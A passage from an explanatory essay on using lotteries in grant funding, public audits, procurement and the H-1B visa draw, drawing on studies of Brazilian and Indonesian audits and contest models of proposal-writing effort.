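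The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, gives chance a larger role. Its fellows check whether each application for a Small Research Grant, worth up to £10,000, meets a quality threshold, and the Academy picks the winners at random from those that do. New Zealand's Health Research Council has run a similar scheme since 2013, with grants of NZ$150,000, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026). Its reviewers answer yes or no to whether the research could be transformative and whether the proposal is exploratory but viable, according to DORA, the Declaration on Research Assessment. A proposal enters the draw if most reviewers answer yes to both. This design is the closest of the three to a quantilizer, which also draws from a top fraction.

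Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education holds the draw before any peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studied the foundation's Freiraum programme, which funds new approaches to university teaching. In 2024, applicants submitted 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation removed the ineligible ones, drew 500 of the remaining 5,792 and invited those applicants to write full proposals. It received 461 and funded 152 after peer review. An eligible applicant had about a 9% chance of being drawn, and about 30% of those drawn received funding.

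### Why competition wastes effort

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, use the economic theory of contests to ask how much science a funding round costs. Each researcher has an idea of scientific value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. Writing uses time that could have gone into research, so the model counts its cost as lost science. Stronger proposals cost more, but a good idea is easier to write up convincingly than a poor one. Some of the cost comes back because writing sharpens the idea. The researcher chooses the proposal strength x that maximizes

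(v₀ + v) · η(x) − (1 − k) · c(v, x).

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, c(v, x) is the cost of writing it, and k is the share of that cost the researcher recovers. The term v₀ is the private reward for winning, such as prestige or promotion, which adds nothing to science.

Effort rises because the chance η(x) depends on what everyone else writes. Suppose reviewers rank proposals perfectly and the funder pays for the top 15%. A researcher just inside that group must write a proposal so strong that the researcher just outside it would not find it worth matching. That rival would be willing to put in work worth up to the full value of the grant, so the standard rises until a proposal takes about that much work. Everyone with a better idea has to meet the same standard. Little of this extra work improves the research, and researchers do it mainly to stay ahead of others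 who are doing the same.

A partial lottery reduces the effort researchers put into proposals in two ways. Suppose the top 45% of researchers qualify and a draw funds a third of them, so 15% still receive grants. Qualifying now brings only a one-in-three chance of a grant, so it is worth a third as much effort. It also takes less effort to qualify, because the strongest rival a researcher must beat has a weaker idea. In Gross and Bergstrom's basic example, ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, poor ones are common, and a third of the effort spent on writing is recovered. With perfect reviewers, a researcher whose idea is worth 0.8 loses science worth 0.63 to proposal writing in the competition and 0.10 in the lottery.

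| Funding rule | Average value of a funded project | Science lost to writing, per funded project | Net gain | Net gain if winning also brings a private reward of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, top 45% funded | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Competition, top 15% funded | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The lottery gives up about 0.14 of value per project and saves about 0.25 of effort. Its row matches the first row because, as Gross and Bergstrom prove, the gain per funded project depends on the share of applicants who qualify, not the share who win. They also prove that when reviewers rank perfectly and the funder can pay for only one of many proposals, the science lost to writing proposals equals the value of the funded project. The last column shows that private rewards can make a competition worse than no programme,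 since researchers will give up science for promotion.

Gross and Bergstrom did not fit these numbers to data. Their model leaves out the time reviewers spend and assumes that the set of ideas stays the same when the rules change. Assuming perfect reviewers also makes competition look worse than it is. Applicants have less reason to keep polishing a proposal if reviewers cannot tell a very good one from an excellent one, so the poor agreement on real panels already saves some effort.

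The results of two reforms fit the model's account of effort. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first-round proposal, partly to reduce applicants' workload, but the total workload hardly fell and the divisions later dropped the system. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on their applications than before. If effort depends on the size of the prize and the number of winners, a shorter form leads people to work harder on each page. But Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that directly compared a lottery with a competition.

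### Who applies and who wins

Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). To test whether the lottery caused the rise, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes before and after the change. They found about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond, who runs the academy's research funding, told Nature that some people had previously ruled themselves out because they expected applicants from more famous universities to win, 虎嗅网 reports.

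This broadly fits the contest model, since a lower bar makes entering worthwhile for more people. But if the number of grants stays the same, almost doubling the number of applicants nearly halves their average chance of getting one.

Much of the change in who won came from the change in who applied. Asian and Asian British researchers rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners, so the gap stayed at two percentage points. For all non-white researchers together, interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* show a rise from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners, which almost closed the gap. A fair draw favours no group within its pool, so any lasting gap has to come from the quality check.

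The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), another UK funder, introduced a smaller lottery that had less effect. NERC funds its highest-rated proposals outright and draws lots among the next tier. NERC (2025) counted about 605 applications both in four rounds before the lottery began and in four rounds after. However, the total could not have grown much, because NERC limits how many applications each institution can submit. White, male and non-disabled applicants did better both before and after. NERC calculated that even a draw among all fundable proposals could have done little to close these gaps, since most of them arose when reviewers sorted proposals into tiers.

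In the German programme, women made up 40.8% of applicants and 38.0% of winners in 2022, the year before the lottery. In 2024 they made up 45.1% of applicants and 47.4% of winners. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) describes this as an increase of almost a quarter in women's chance of success, but the figure is the increase in their share of the winners, which depends on how many women apply.

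The comparison is also unusual because in 2022 the foundation accepted full proposals in order of arrival and stopped at 600, instead of running an ordinary competition. That may have favoured people who could set aside other work to write quickly, so the later rise could reflect the end of this first-come, first-served rule as much as the start of the lottery. Luebber and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase, and the results for winners were barely significant (p = 0.047 in 2023 and 0.043 in 2024). They would not have been significant in a standard two-sided test.

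### What the German lottery saved

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million in working time for applicants, reviewers and staff, about 8% of the €50 million available. They estimate that an ordinary competition would have cost €13.13 million, or 26%, which would make the saving 68%. The foundation never ran that competition, so the higher figure comes from a simulation. It relies on a survey that asked applicants how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without a lottery, and only about one in six responded.

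The survey also shows that a lottery does not stop people from working on their entries. Applicants reported spending an average of 6.1 hours on the 1,500-character outline, and their collaborators another 4.6 hours. If those averages hold for everyone, the outlines took about 65,000 hours, roughly twice the time spent on the 461 full proposals. Some of this time presumably went into planning the project, but polishing an outline that was already eligible could not improve its chance in the draw.

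### Does a lottery reduce gaming?

The British, NERC and German figures on applicants and winners concern fairness, and the German savings concern cost, but none of them measures gaming. The case that lotteries reduce gaming rests mainly on the contest model, with some support from the two failed reforms. The studies of reviewer agreement add only that a draw near the funding line discards little reliable information.

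Lotteries also create new ways to game the result. When applying takes little effort, one research group can submit several applications, and the German foundation had to exclude identical or very similar outlines from the same group. Reviewers can also influence the odds. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, report on a small lottery at the University of Leeds, where one reviewer noticed that passing more applications would lower each one's chance. A reviewer who favours one application therefore has a reason to fail its rivals, and a yes-or-no threshold makes that easy.

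The Leeds organisers also planned to check the winners' gender, race, disability and career stage, and to redraw if the result favoured a privileged group by chance. They meant this as a safeguard and did not need it, but a draw that organisers can repeat until they like the result is open to abuse. If balance between groups matters, building it into the rules beforehand would be safer.

Resubmission is another problem. Adrien Peyrache, a neuroscientist who reviews for Canada's main health research funder, writes in The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) that his panel was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time. He expects a lottery to reduce strategic resubmission. But it might increase resubmission, because applicants who pass the threshold and lose the draw can resubmit the same proposal the next year, unless the funder limits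 repeat entries.

### Proposals written with AI

Generative AI has made proposals easier to write at a time when funders are struggling to handle the number they receive. In April 2026 the president of the European Research Council said that panels designed for 50 to 150 applications were facing more than 250, according to 虎嗅网. The council planned to make some rejected applicants wait an extra year before reapplying, but withdrew the plan for four of its schemes after more than 1,000 researchers protested. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also attributes the number of applications to tighter budgets, which leave researchers competing for fewer grants.

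In the contest model, making proposals easier to write does not reduce waste. If AI halved the effort needed to write a proposal of a given quality, applicants would write stronger ones until they had given up as much science as before. A worse problem arises if AI makes a poor idea as easy to present well as a good one, because reviewers then learn less from proposals. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect panels to respond by relying more on preliminary data and track record, which partly reflect who won grants before. They cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers with almost the same scores, in which those who narrowly won received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost.

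A lottery would weaken that cycle by letting chance decide such close cases, but it does not make proposals more informative. The British Academy's fellows still have to judge quality from a written application, and if AI helps weak proposals over the threshold, they get the same chance as strong ones. The German design is less exposed in one respect, because reviewers read only 500 proposals however many people enter and can give each more attention. But its short outlines are easy to produce in bulk with AI, so checks for duplicate entries matter more.

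UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, announced eight measures in September 2026 to adapt its assessment to AI and cut processing times by at least half by 2031. As UKRI lists them, they are:

- limits on applications where it expects high demand
- larger and longer awards
- more freedom for programme directors to choose assessment methods
- interviews for higher-risk awards
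- more reviewing of applicants by one another
- early rejection by staff
- weighted criteria
- a trial of AI assessment on past applications

None of the eight is a lottery, although NERC, which is part of UKRI, already runs one. It would be awkward for UKRI to introduce a lottery after its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision".

The limits on demand could bring back problems that lotteries avoid. They usually cap applications from each university, which then has to choose whom to put forward. Luebber and colleagues argue that this moves the work and the bias to the universities instead of removing them. A draw among short outlines would also reduce the number of full proposals, without requiring universities to hold internal contests.

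### Objections

Critics object that a lottery discards expert judgement. The philosopher of science Baptiste Bedessem argues in a 2020 paper, summarised by 虎嗅网, that a project's value depends on how it fits into existing knowledge, including the methods it builds on and the problems it answers. Choosing at random ignores this fit, which a reviewer who knows the field can assess.

Wang's study supports the view that scores are still informative below the cutoff. It compares ways of choosing a few more papers to accept from 10,625 that a leading machine-learning conference rejected. Papers with the highest average scores later attracted more citations than a random selection would have. Papers that one reviewer rated far above the others attracted about as many citations as the random selection.

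That comparison puts lotteries at a disadvantage, because Wang's draw included all the rejected papers, even the weakest, while funders usually draw from proposals that have passed a quality check. For grants, however, reviewers did less well. Among 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants that Wang cites, review rankings were hardly better than guessing at identifying which would produce a top-10% paper. But all of those grants were funded, and reviewers might have done better if the rejected projects had also gone ahead. Together, this evidence supports a Swiss-style draw more clearly than a draw among all proposals above a low bar.

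The German design is at particular risk of losing an outstanding idea at once, because it doesn't judge quality before the draw. Krach, one of the study's authors, accepted this in Times Higher Education. His colleague Luebber replied that hardly any data show that other systems find such ideas more reliably.

Another worry is that easier entry attracts weak proposals. The British Academy has received more applications since its lottery began, but about 60% have passed the quality check in every round. German reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. Neither result shows how good the funded projects were. The contest model predicts somewhat lower average quality. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years were too short to judge the outcomes of two-year grants.

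Lotteries may also be hard to defend in public. When Barnett's team suggested one to Australian funders about ten years ago, the response was "very negative and fearful", and one official worried that a lottery would make the funder look as if it did not know what it was doing. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, agree that politics is a major barrier, because agencies are reluctant to admit how poor reviewers are at ranking proposals.

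Researchers are divided over grant lotteries. In New Zealand, 63% of surveyed applicants supported a lottery if reviewers first removed ineligible proposals and the rest were about equally good, and support was higher among winners than losers. At Leeds, three of the twelve applicants who answered a questionnaire said the element of chance had put them off, though they still applied. In Germany, 49.6% of applicants preferred the lottery and 47.8% an ordinary competition. Most liked that the lottery saved work, but only 35% thought it was fairer and 25% expected it to fund better projects.

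## Random audits and contract lotteries in public spending

Grant lotteries decide who receives public money. Governments also use lotteries to decide whose spending to audit, and some economists have proposed them for choosing the firms that build roads or supply hospitals. The main worry in both cases is theft, and researchers have measured how much of it audits prevent.

### When cheating pays

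Economists usually treat cheating as a bet. An official who can steal an amount G, and who would lose F if caught, gains on average by cheating when

G > p · F,

where p is the chance of getting caught. The loss F includes repaying the money as well as any fine, lost job or damaged reputation. The chance p is the probability of an audit multiplied by the probability that the auditors find evidence good enough to punish someone.

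Suppose a mayor can pad a road contract by $10,000 and would lose $40,000 if caught. The mayor then gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of being caught is below 25%. If auditors visit 30% of towns and prove every theft in the towns they visit, the expected loss is $12,000, so the mayor does better by staying honest. If they can prove only half of those thefts, the expected loss falls to $6,000, which is less than the $10,000 gained by cheating.

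Now take ten such towns and enough auditors for three visits a year, and assume again that they prove every theft. If they draw the three towns by lot, each mayor faces a 30% chance and none of the ten gains by stealing. If they publish a rota, the three mayors who expect a visit stay honest and the other seven can steal safely. (An audit that looks back over several years removes some of this safety.)

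A lottery can also spread audits too thinly. With only two audits a year, each mayor's expected loss from stealing is $8,000, so all ten steal, while a rota would stop two of them. An agency with so few auditors may do better by announcing a crackdown on a few towns. Real mayors differ in how much they can steal and how much they fear getting caught, so even a lottery with few audits would probably deter some of them.

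*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial in Chile that tested how predictability affected inspections of vendors who sold illegal fish. Mystery shoppers tracked what the vendors did each day. Inspections on a predictable schedule worked less well. Frequent inspections also worked less well, because they helped vendors learn how to exploit loopholes. According to the 2019 version of the paper, a campaign to inform consumers achieved two thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. The campaign was also easier to run, and the government chose to expand it instead.

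### Hiding what will count

An organisation can also hide which results it will reward. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended keeping the content of civil service examinations secret so that candidates would study the whole subject. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, ask when such secrecy works. One of their examples is an American law school ranking with published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures.

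In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks but does not know which one the worker finds easier. If a published rule pays the same rate for both, the worker does only the easier task. The employer could offer a contract that pays more for task 2, to persuade workers who dislike it. But workers who already prefer task 2 would choose that contract too, and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with pay proportional to results can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

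A draw can. The employer announces that a fair coin will decide which task earns the higher rate, and the worker chooses how to divide the effort without knowing the result. Neglecting a task is now a gamble, and a worker who dislikes risk will hedge by doing some of each. The remaining gap between the two efforts is

gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [r · β · (1 − k)].

λ is the cost of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, β is the higher rate of pay, k is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one, and r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. Suppose the harder task is 20% more costly (λ = 1.2), only the task the coin selects is paid (k = 0), β is 2 and r is 1. The worker then puts 0.46 units of effort into the easier task and 0.37 into the harder one. A published rule that paid both tasks equally and produced the same overall effort would get 0.91 units on the easier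 task and none on the harder one.

The employer has to pay for this balance, because a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published rule is better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. They consider only simple pay formulas, and a complicated published contract could in principle do better than randomizing, though few workers might understand it.

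The worker in this model knows the exact odds but not the result of the draw. A vaguer rule, under which a manager decides afterwards what counted, can encourage the same hedging. But it also lets the manager take bribes for that decision, so a public body that worries about bribery has reason to prefer a random draw.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazilian municipalities receive federal money for schools, health care and sanitation, and mayors spend it with little federal oversight. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office, the CGU, began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery. Those with up to 500,000 inhabitants are eligible, and the CGU soon settled on drawing about 60 at a time. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to examine spending from the previous three to four years. It also chooses at random which projects they inspect, so mayors cannot know in advance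 which accounts will be examined. By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

A municipality's chance of being selected in any one draw averaged 1.3%. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors could not calculate the chance over a term in advance, because the number of draws depended on the federal budget and varied from one to seven a year.

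*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities that the CGU was auditing for the first time with others in the same draws that it had audited before. The auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities. Avis and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the audited money had been diverted, so the reduction was worth about 355,000 reais per municipality per year. Earlier audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents.

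Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so a mayor who knew that chance exactly would have had no reason to behave better after an audit. Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors instead estimate it from their own and their neighbours' experience. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption. The researchers found no such effect where there were no local media to spread the news.

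Mayors seem to have feared the courts more than the voters. A past audit made a police crackdown or a conviction about 20% more likely. Using a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues estimate that legal consequences account for 72% of the fall in corruption. They also checked whether mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better, and found no support for that.

The 7.9% figure leaves out part of the lottery's effect. Every municipality compared faced the same threat of an audit, so any reduction in corruption that the threat caused in all of them cancels out. An experiment by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, which Avis and colleagues summarise, comes closer to measuring the effect of the threat itself. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share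 of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

The lottery seems to have had less effect on the staff working under mayors. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that the staff's only short-run improvement was in management practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### Certain audits on Indonesian roads

The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*). In randomly chosen areas, Olken's field staff told villages before construction began that an audit was certain, and the government audit agency later confirmed this by letter.

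To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug ten core samples from each finished road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers what wages the project had paid. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears without theft. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

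Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with it. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than the rest. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections the auditors ordered.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. In the formula, the chance of an audit was 100%, but the chance of usable evidence was much lower. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as incorrectly kept expenditure ledgers or missing tender documents. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main penalty was having the findings read out at a public meeting. Olken estimates that guaranteed audits cut missing spending to about 6% in villages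 whose heads faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

Some of the cheating seems to have moved to hiring. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not check whether paid workers were related to the officials in charge. When an audit was certain, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of nepotism, not proof. If officials had hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, they would probably also have hired more villagers with many social ties, who should be reliable too, but he found no similar rise among them. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

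Even without the extra audits, officials stole in the way that was harder to check. They reported prices for materials that matched market prices almost exactly, but took money by claiming for rocks, sand and labour that the project had never used. Measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging it up, which is harder than looking up the price.

Audits may also weaken other forms of supervision. Olken separately invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, and in some villages he handed out anonymous comment forms. These measures had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people monitor less when they can rely on the government to do it.

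### Drawing lots for contracts

Audits usually take place after an official has chosen a contractor. *When can lotteries improve public procurement processes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2022) models the effect of adding a lottery to that choice. In the paper's first model, a procurement officer knows each firm's costs, picks the cheapest firm and reimburses its expenses. With probability θ, bad luck adds an amount D to the cost. A corrupt officer and the chosen firm can claim D even when nothing went wrong, and share it. If a fraction σ of officers are corrupt, this adds σ(1 − θ)D to the average bill.

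Drawing the winner at random from all the firms that pass a technical check (prequalification) prevents the officer from taking bribes to choose the winner. But it also ignores what the officer knows about the firms, so the government pays for an average firm instead of the cheapest. As a compromise, the officer could name the two cheapest firms and someone else could draw one of them. If firms' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this costs 1/(2(N + 1)) more on average than always taking the cheapest of N firms.

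The table compares the three methods when 30% of officers are corrupt, bad luck occurs half the time and D is 0.4, so corruption adds 0.06 to the average bill. The table leaves out the cost of genuine bad luck, which is the same under every method.

| Prequalified firms | Officer picks one | Officer picks two, draw decides | Draw among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
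| 19 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

When there are many firms, the second cheapest is nearly as cheap as the cheapest, so the two-firm draw costs little. The model assumes that this draw stops bribery as well as a draw among all firms, which costs more and is therefore always worse in the model. It also assumes that every prequalified firm can do the job, so the quality of the work depends on prequalification.

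The claim that the two-firm draw stops bribery is the weakest part of the argument. With the draw, a bribe buys only an even chance of the contract, which by itself would make bribes smaller but not end them. Estache and colleagues argue that no officer would dare to take a bribe, because a firm that paid and lost the draw would have a strong reason to report it. But a firm that owed the bribe only if it won would have less to complain about, especially if it hoped to be named again for the next contract.

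The model also assumes there is no corruption after the draw, when the officer and the winner could still agree to inflate the costs. Officers may resent losing control, so Estache and colleagues suggest letting them handle the later negotiations and have some control over running the lottery. That would restore opportunities for corruption that the lottery was meant to remove. Venice had a similar weakness, since anyone who controlled the draw had no need to bribe the electors.

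Their second proposal, the "third-price lottery", is for auctions, where the winner depends on the bids rather than an officer's judgement. Officials therefore have less influence to sell, and the lottery instead targets firms that promise a low price and later default or demand more money. Suppose four firms offer discounts of 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% on a maximum price of $1 million. In a standard second-price auction, the first firm wins and must give the second-highest discount, so the government pays $650,000. In the third-price lottery, a draw picks one of the top two firms and the winner gives the third-highest discount, so the government pays $700,000. A firm's bid affects whether it enters the draw but not the price it receives if it wins, so it has no reason to bid anything except the largest discount it can accept.

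The highest bidder is often a bad choice because firms with no reputation to protect can bid recklessly and abandon the contract if costs rise. Estache and colleagues simulated auctions with six bidders, half of them firms of this kind, and a 50% chance that costs would rise by 40% of the project's value.

| | Second-price auction | Third-price lottery | Draw among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average discount | just over 60% | just under 50% | none |
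| Winners with no reputation to protect | three quarters | two thirds | half |
| Winners that deliver even if costs rise | about 30% | about 50% | 80% |

Whether the better delivery is worth the higher price depends on how much a default costs society. In a wider set of simulations with the same rise in costs, when a default cost society as much as the whole project was worth, the public's net benefit was 0.09 of the project's value under the third-price lottery and 0.06 under the auction. When a default cost half as much, the net benefit was 0.20 under the third-price lottery and 0.22 under the auction. The draw among all firms left the public with a loss in both cases, because firms do not offer discounts that cannot improve their chances.

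Governments have little experience with awarding contracts by lottery. Estache and colleagues know of only one large programme, in Uruguay, which draws contractors for small public works from all prequalified firms. A 2020 study by Milenko Fadic found that the winners gained in the short term but did not grow faster afterwards. Several countries, including Italy, Japan and Peru, have used auctions in which the bid closest to the average wins. These can in effect become lotteries among identical bids, because if all the other firms offer no discount, a firm that offers one moves away from the average and loses.

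Many contracts instead go to the firm with the best weighted score for price and quality. Firms can tailor their bids to the weights, and a corrupt official can change the weights for a bribe. Estache and colleagues suggest drawing the weights at random within limits, which would apply the idea of Ederer and colleagues to procurement.

### Random or targeted inspection

Estache and colleagues also combine the two-firm draw with audits. An officer who names two firms is not audited, while one who insists on a single firm is audited with probability q. By the deterrence formula, if corruption would bring in 0.2, a guilty verdict carries a penalty of 1 and auditors recognise guilt 80% of the time, then q must be at least 25%. Corrupt officers then prefer the draw, and only honest officers who consider one firm clearly better name a single firm. Every audit therefore falls on an honest officer,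 and the agency will be tempted to stop auditing. It would have to commit to the audits in advance, for instance by assigning them to independent auditors.

In this scheme, the agency targets a suspicious choice but still inspects at random among the officers who make it. Other audits can also combine targeting with randomness. Suppose the mayors of 20 towns can each steal $30,000, the mayors of 80 other towns can each steal only $5,000, and the penalty is $100,000 everywhere. An agency can afford 14 audits, and its auditors prove every theft in the towns they audit.

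- With equal chances, every mayor faces an expected loss of $14,000. This deters the 80 but not the 20.
- If all 14 audits go to the 20 high-risk towns, mayors there stay honest, but the other 80 know they are safe.
- If the agency draws seven towns from each group, the expected loss is $35,000 in the high-risk towns and $8,750 in the rest, which is enough to deter everyone.

The weighted draw needs reliable information about which towns are at risk. A risk score is a proxy, and officials who know how it works can keep their own score low. Whoever sets the weights could also use them to protect friends or harass opponents. Giving every town an equal chance avoids both problems but wastes audits on towns where there is little to steal.

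Targeting may work better when it is brief, a possibility that Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues consider in designing a campaign against drunk driving in India. Offenders need time to notice a crackdown. Until they do, police can concentrate on the worst places without causing many offenders to move elsewhere, as critics of policing known hot spots expect them to.

Neither the Brazilian nor the Indonesian research compared random with targeted audits. In Zamboni and Litschig's Brazilian experiment, raising the audit risk by about 20 percentage points cut problem purchases by about 20%, while in Olken's Indonesian villages, raising it by 96 points cut missing spending by about 30%. This fits the idea that a moderate random risk deters more per audit than a guaranteed audit does, although the two studies measured different things and the officials faced different penalties. Random selection would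 not have reduced the hiring of relatives in Indonesia, because no auditor checked who got the jobs.

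## The H-1B visa lottery and other draws that were manipulated

The calculations for grants, audits and contracts mostly assumed that nobody could tamper with the lottery. But employers have manipulated the US lottery for skilled-worker visas, and a programmer rigged several American state lotteries.

### Many entries for one person

The H-1B visa lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require a degree in a specific field. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from an American university. When employers ask for more, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), holds a lottery.

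Until 2020, an employer had to prepare a full petition before it knew whether USCIS would consider it. Since then, an employer has needed only a short online registration to enter the lottery. The fee was still $10 in March 2024, according to EB5 Insights' *USCIS Announces H-1B Cap Initial Registration Final Rule for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). The change avoided wasted paperwork, as the short outlines did in the German grant lottery, but it also made an extra entry almost free. Several employers could register the same person, and each registration counted as a separate entry.

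Suppose each entry wins with probability p. A person with n entries fails only if all of them lose, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one win) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.25, one entry gives a 25% chance, three give 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and six give 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. The formula assumes that entries win or lose independently, which is nearly true in a pool of hundreds of thousands. Each further entry adds less than the one before, and the sixth raises the chance by only 5.9 percentage points. But even the sixth is worth $10 to anyone who values the visa at more than about $170.

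The results of the first electronic lottery, held in 2020, are close to what the formula predicts. The table uses figures that DHS published in October 2023, with p estimated from the people who had one registration.

| Registrations for one person | People | Share selected | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239,888 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 10,238 | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| 3 | 1,946 | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 559 | 88.0% | 91.0% |

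All 289 people with ten or more registrations won.

These gains lower other people's chances. Suppose 100 people compete for 25 places and ten of them enter six times each. Each of those ten now has about a 73% chance, while the chance for each of the other 90 falls from 25% to just under 20%. If everyone enters six times, each person's chance returns to 25%, but everyone has paid six fees.

Extra entries soon became common. The next table gives DHS's counts for the first three years and USCIS's counts of eligible registrations for later years. Registration for each fiscal year takes place in the preceding March.

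| Fiscal year | Registrations | For people with more than one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 274,237 | 34,349 | 13% |
| 2022 | 308,613 | 98,547 | 32% |
| 2023 | 483,927 | 176,444 | 36% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 (new rule) | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

DHS acknowledges that a sought-after worker may have several genuine job offers, so not every repeat entry was an attempt to cheat. But one person had 83 registrations in the 2023 lottery, which genuine offers are unlikely to explain. Before that lottery, DHS began requiring employers to certify that they had not worked with others to raise a candidate's chances unfairly. Repeat registrations still more than doubled the following year. DHS was investigating suspected abuse, but concluded that cases took too long and that changing the selection method would work better.

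Under DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), each person enters the draw once, no matter how many employers register them. If they win, all of those employers may file a petition. Each registration must include a passport or travel document number, and nobody may enter under two documents, since a person with two passports could otherwise count as two people.

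Registrations fell by 38% in the first year of the new rule, while the number of people registered hardly changed, from about 446,000 to 442,000, so almost all of the drop came from fewer repeat entries. The further fall in 2026 is harder to interpret, because USCIS had raised the fee to $215 and the number of people fell too. The higher fee would probably not have stopped the abuse by itself. Under the old rule, with p at 0.25, a sixth entry at $215 would still have been worth buying for anyone who valued the visa at more than about $3,600.

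Employers can still manipulate the lottery in one way, by registering several candidates for a single vacancy. If six candidates each have a 25% chance of selection, the employer has an 82% chance of getting at least one. DHS says it can reject the resulting petitions because such registrations do not represent genuine job offers, but that again relies on catching the employers who do this.

### Extra entries for higher wages

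Since 2026 the government has itself given some workers extra entries. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each worker one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the job offer reaches. The levels compare the offer with typical pay for the same occupation in the same area. If each entry had a 25% chance of being drawn, workers at levels I to IV would have chances of 25%, 44%, 58% and 68%.

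The wage level is a proxy for skill, and an employer can raise it without raising pay. People who commented on the draft rule pointed out several ways to do this:

- **Occupation:** An employer can describe a job as a lower-paid occupation, so that the same salary looks high. One commenter suggested that a manager could pass as an industrial engineer.
- **Location:** A salary that is ordinary in a big city may reach level IV in a small town, and a remote worker's official location can be somewhere cheap.
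- **Hours:** A part-time job can offer a high hourly wage and still cost the employer little.

DHS replied that it can reject petitions that misrepresent a job, and that an employer must use the lowest applicable wage level if someone will work in several places. DHS may also reject a later petition that cuts the wage or moves the worker if it believes the employer was trying to improve the odds. But it accepts that a business may move a job to a cheaper area and keep the salary, as long as the worker really works there, so employers can legally gain entries this way.

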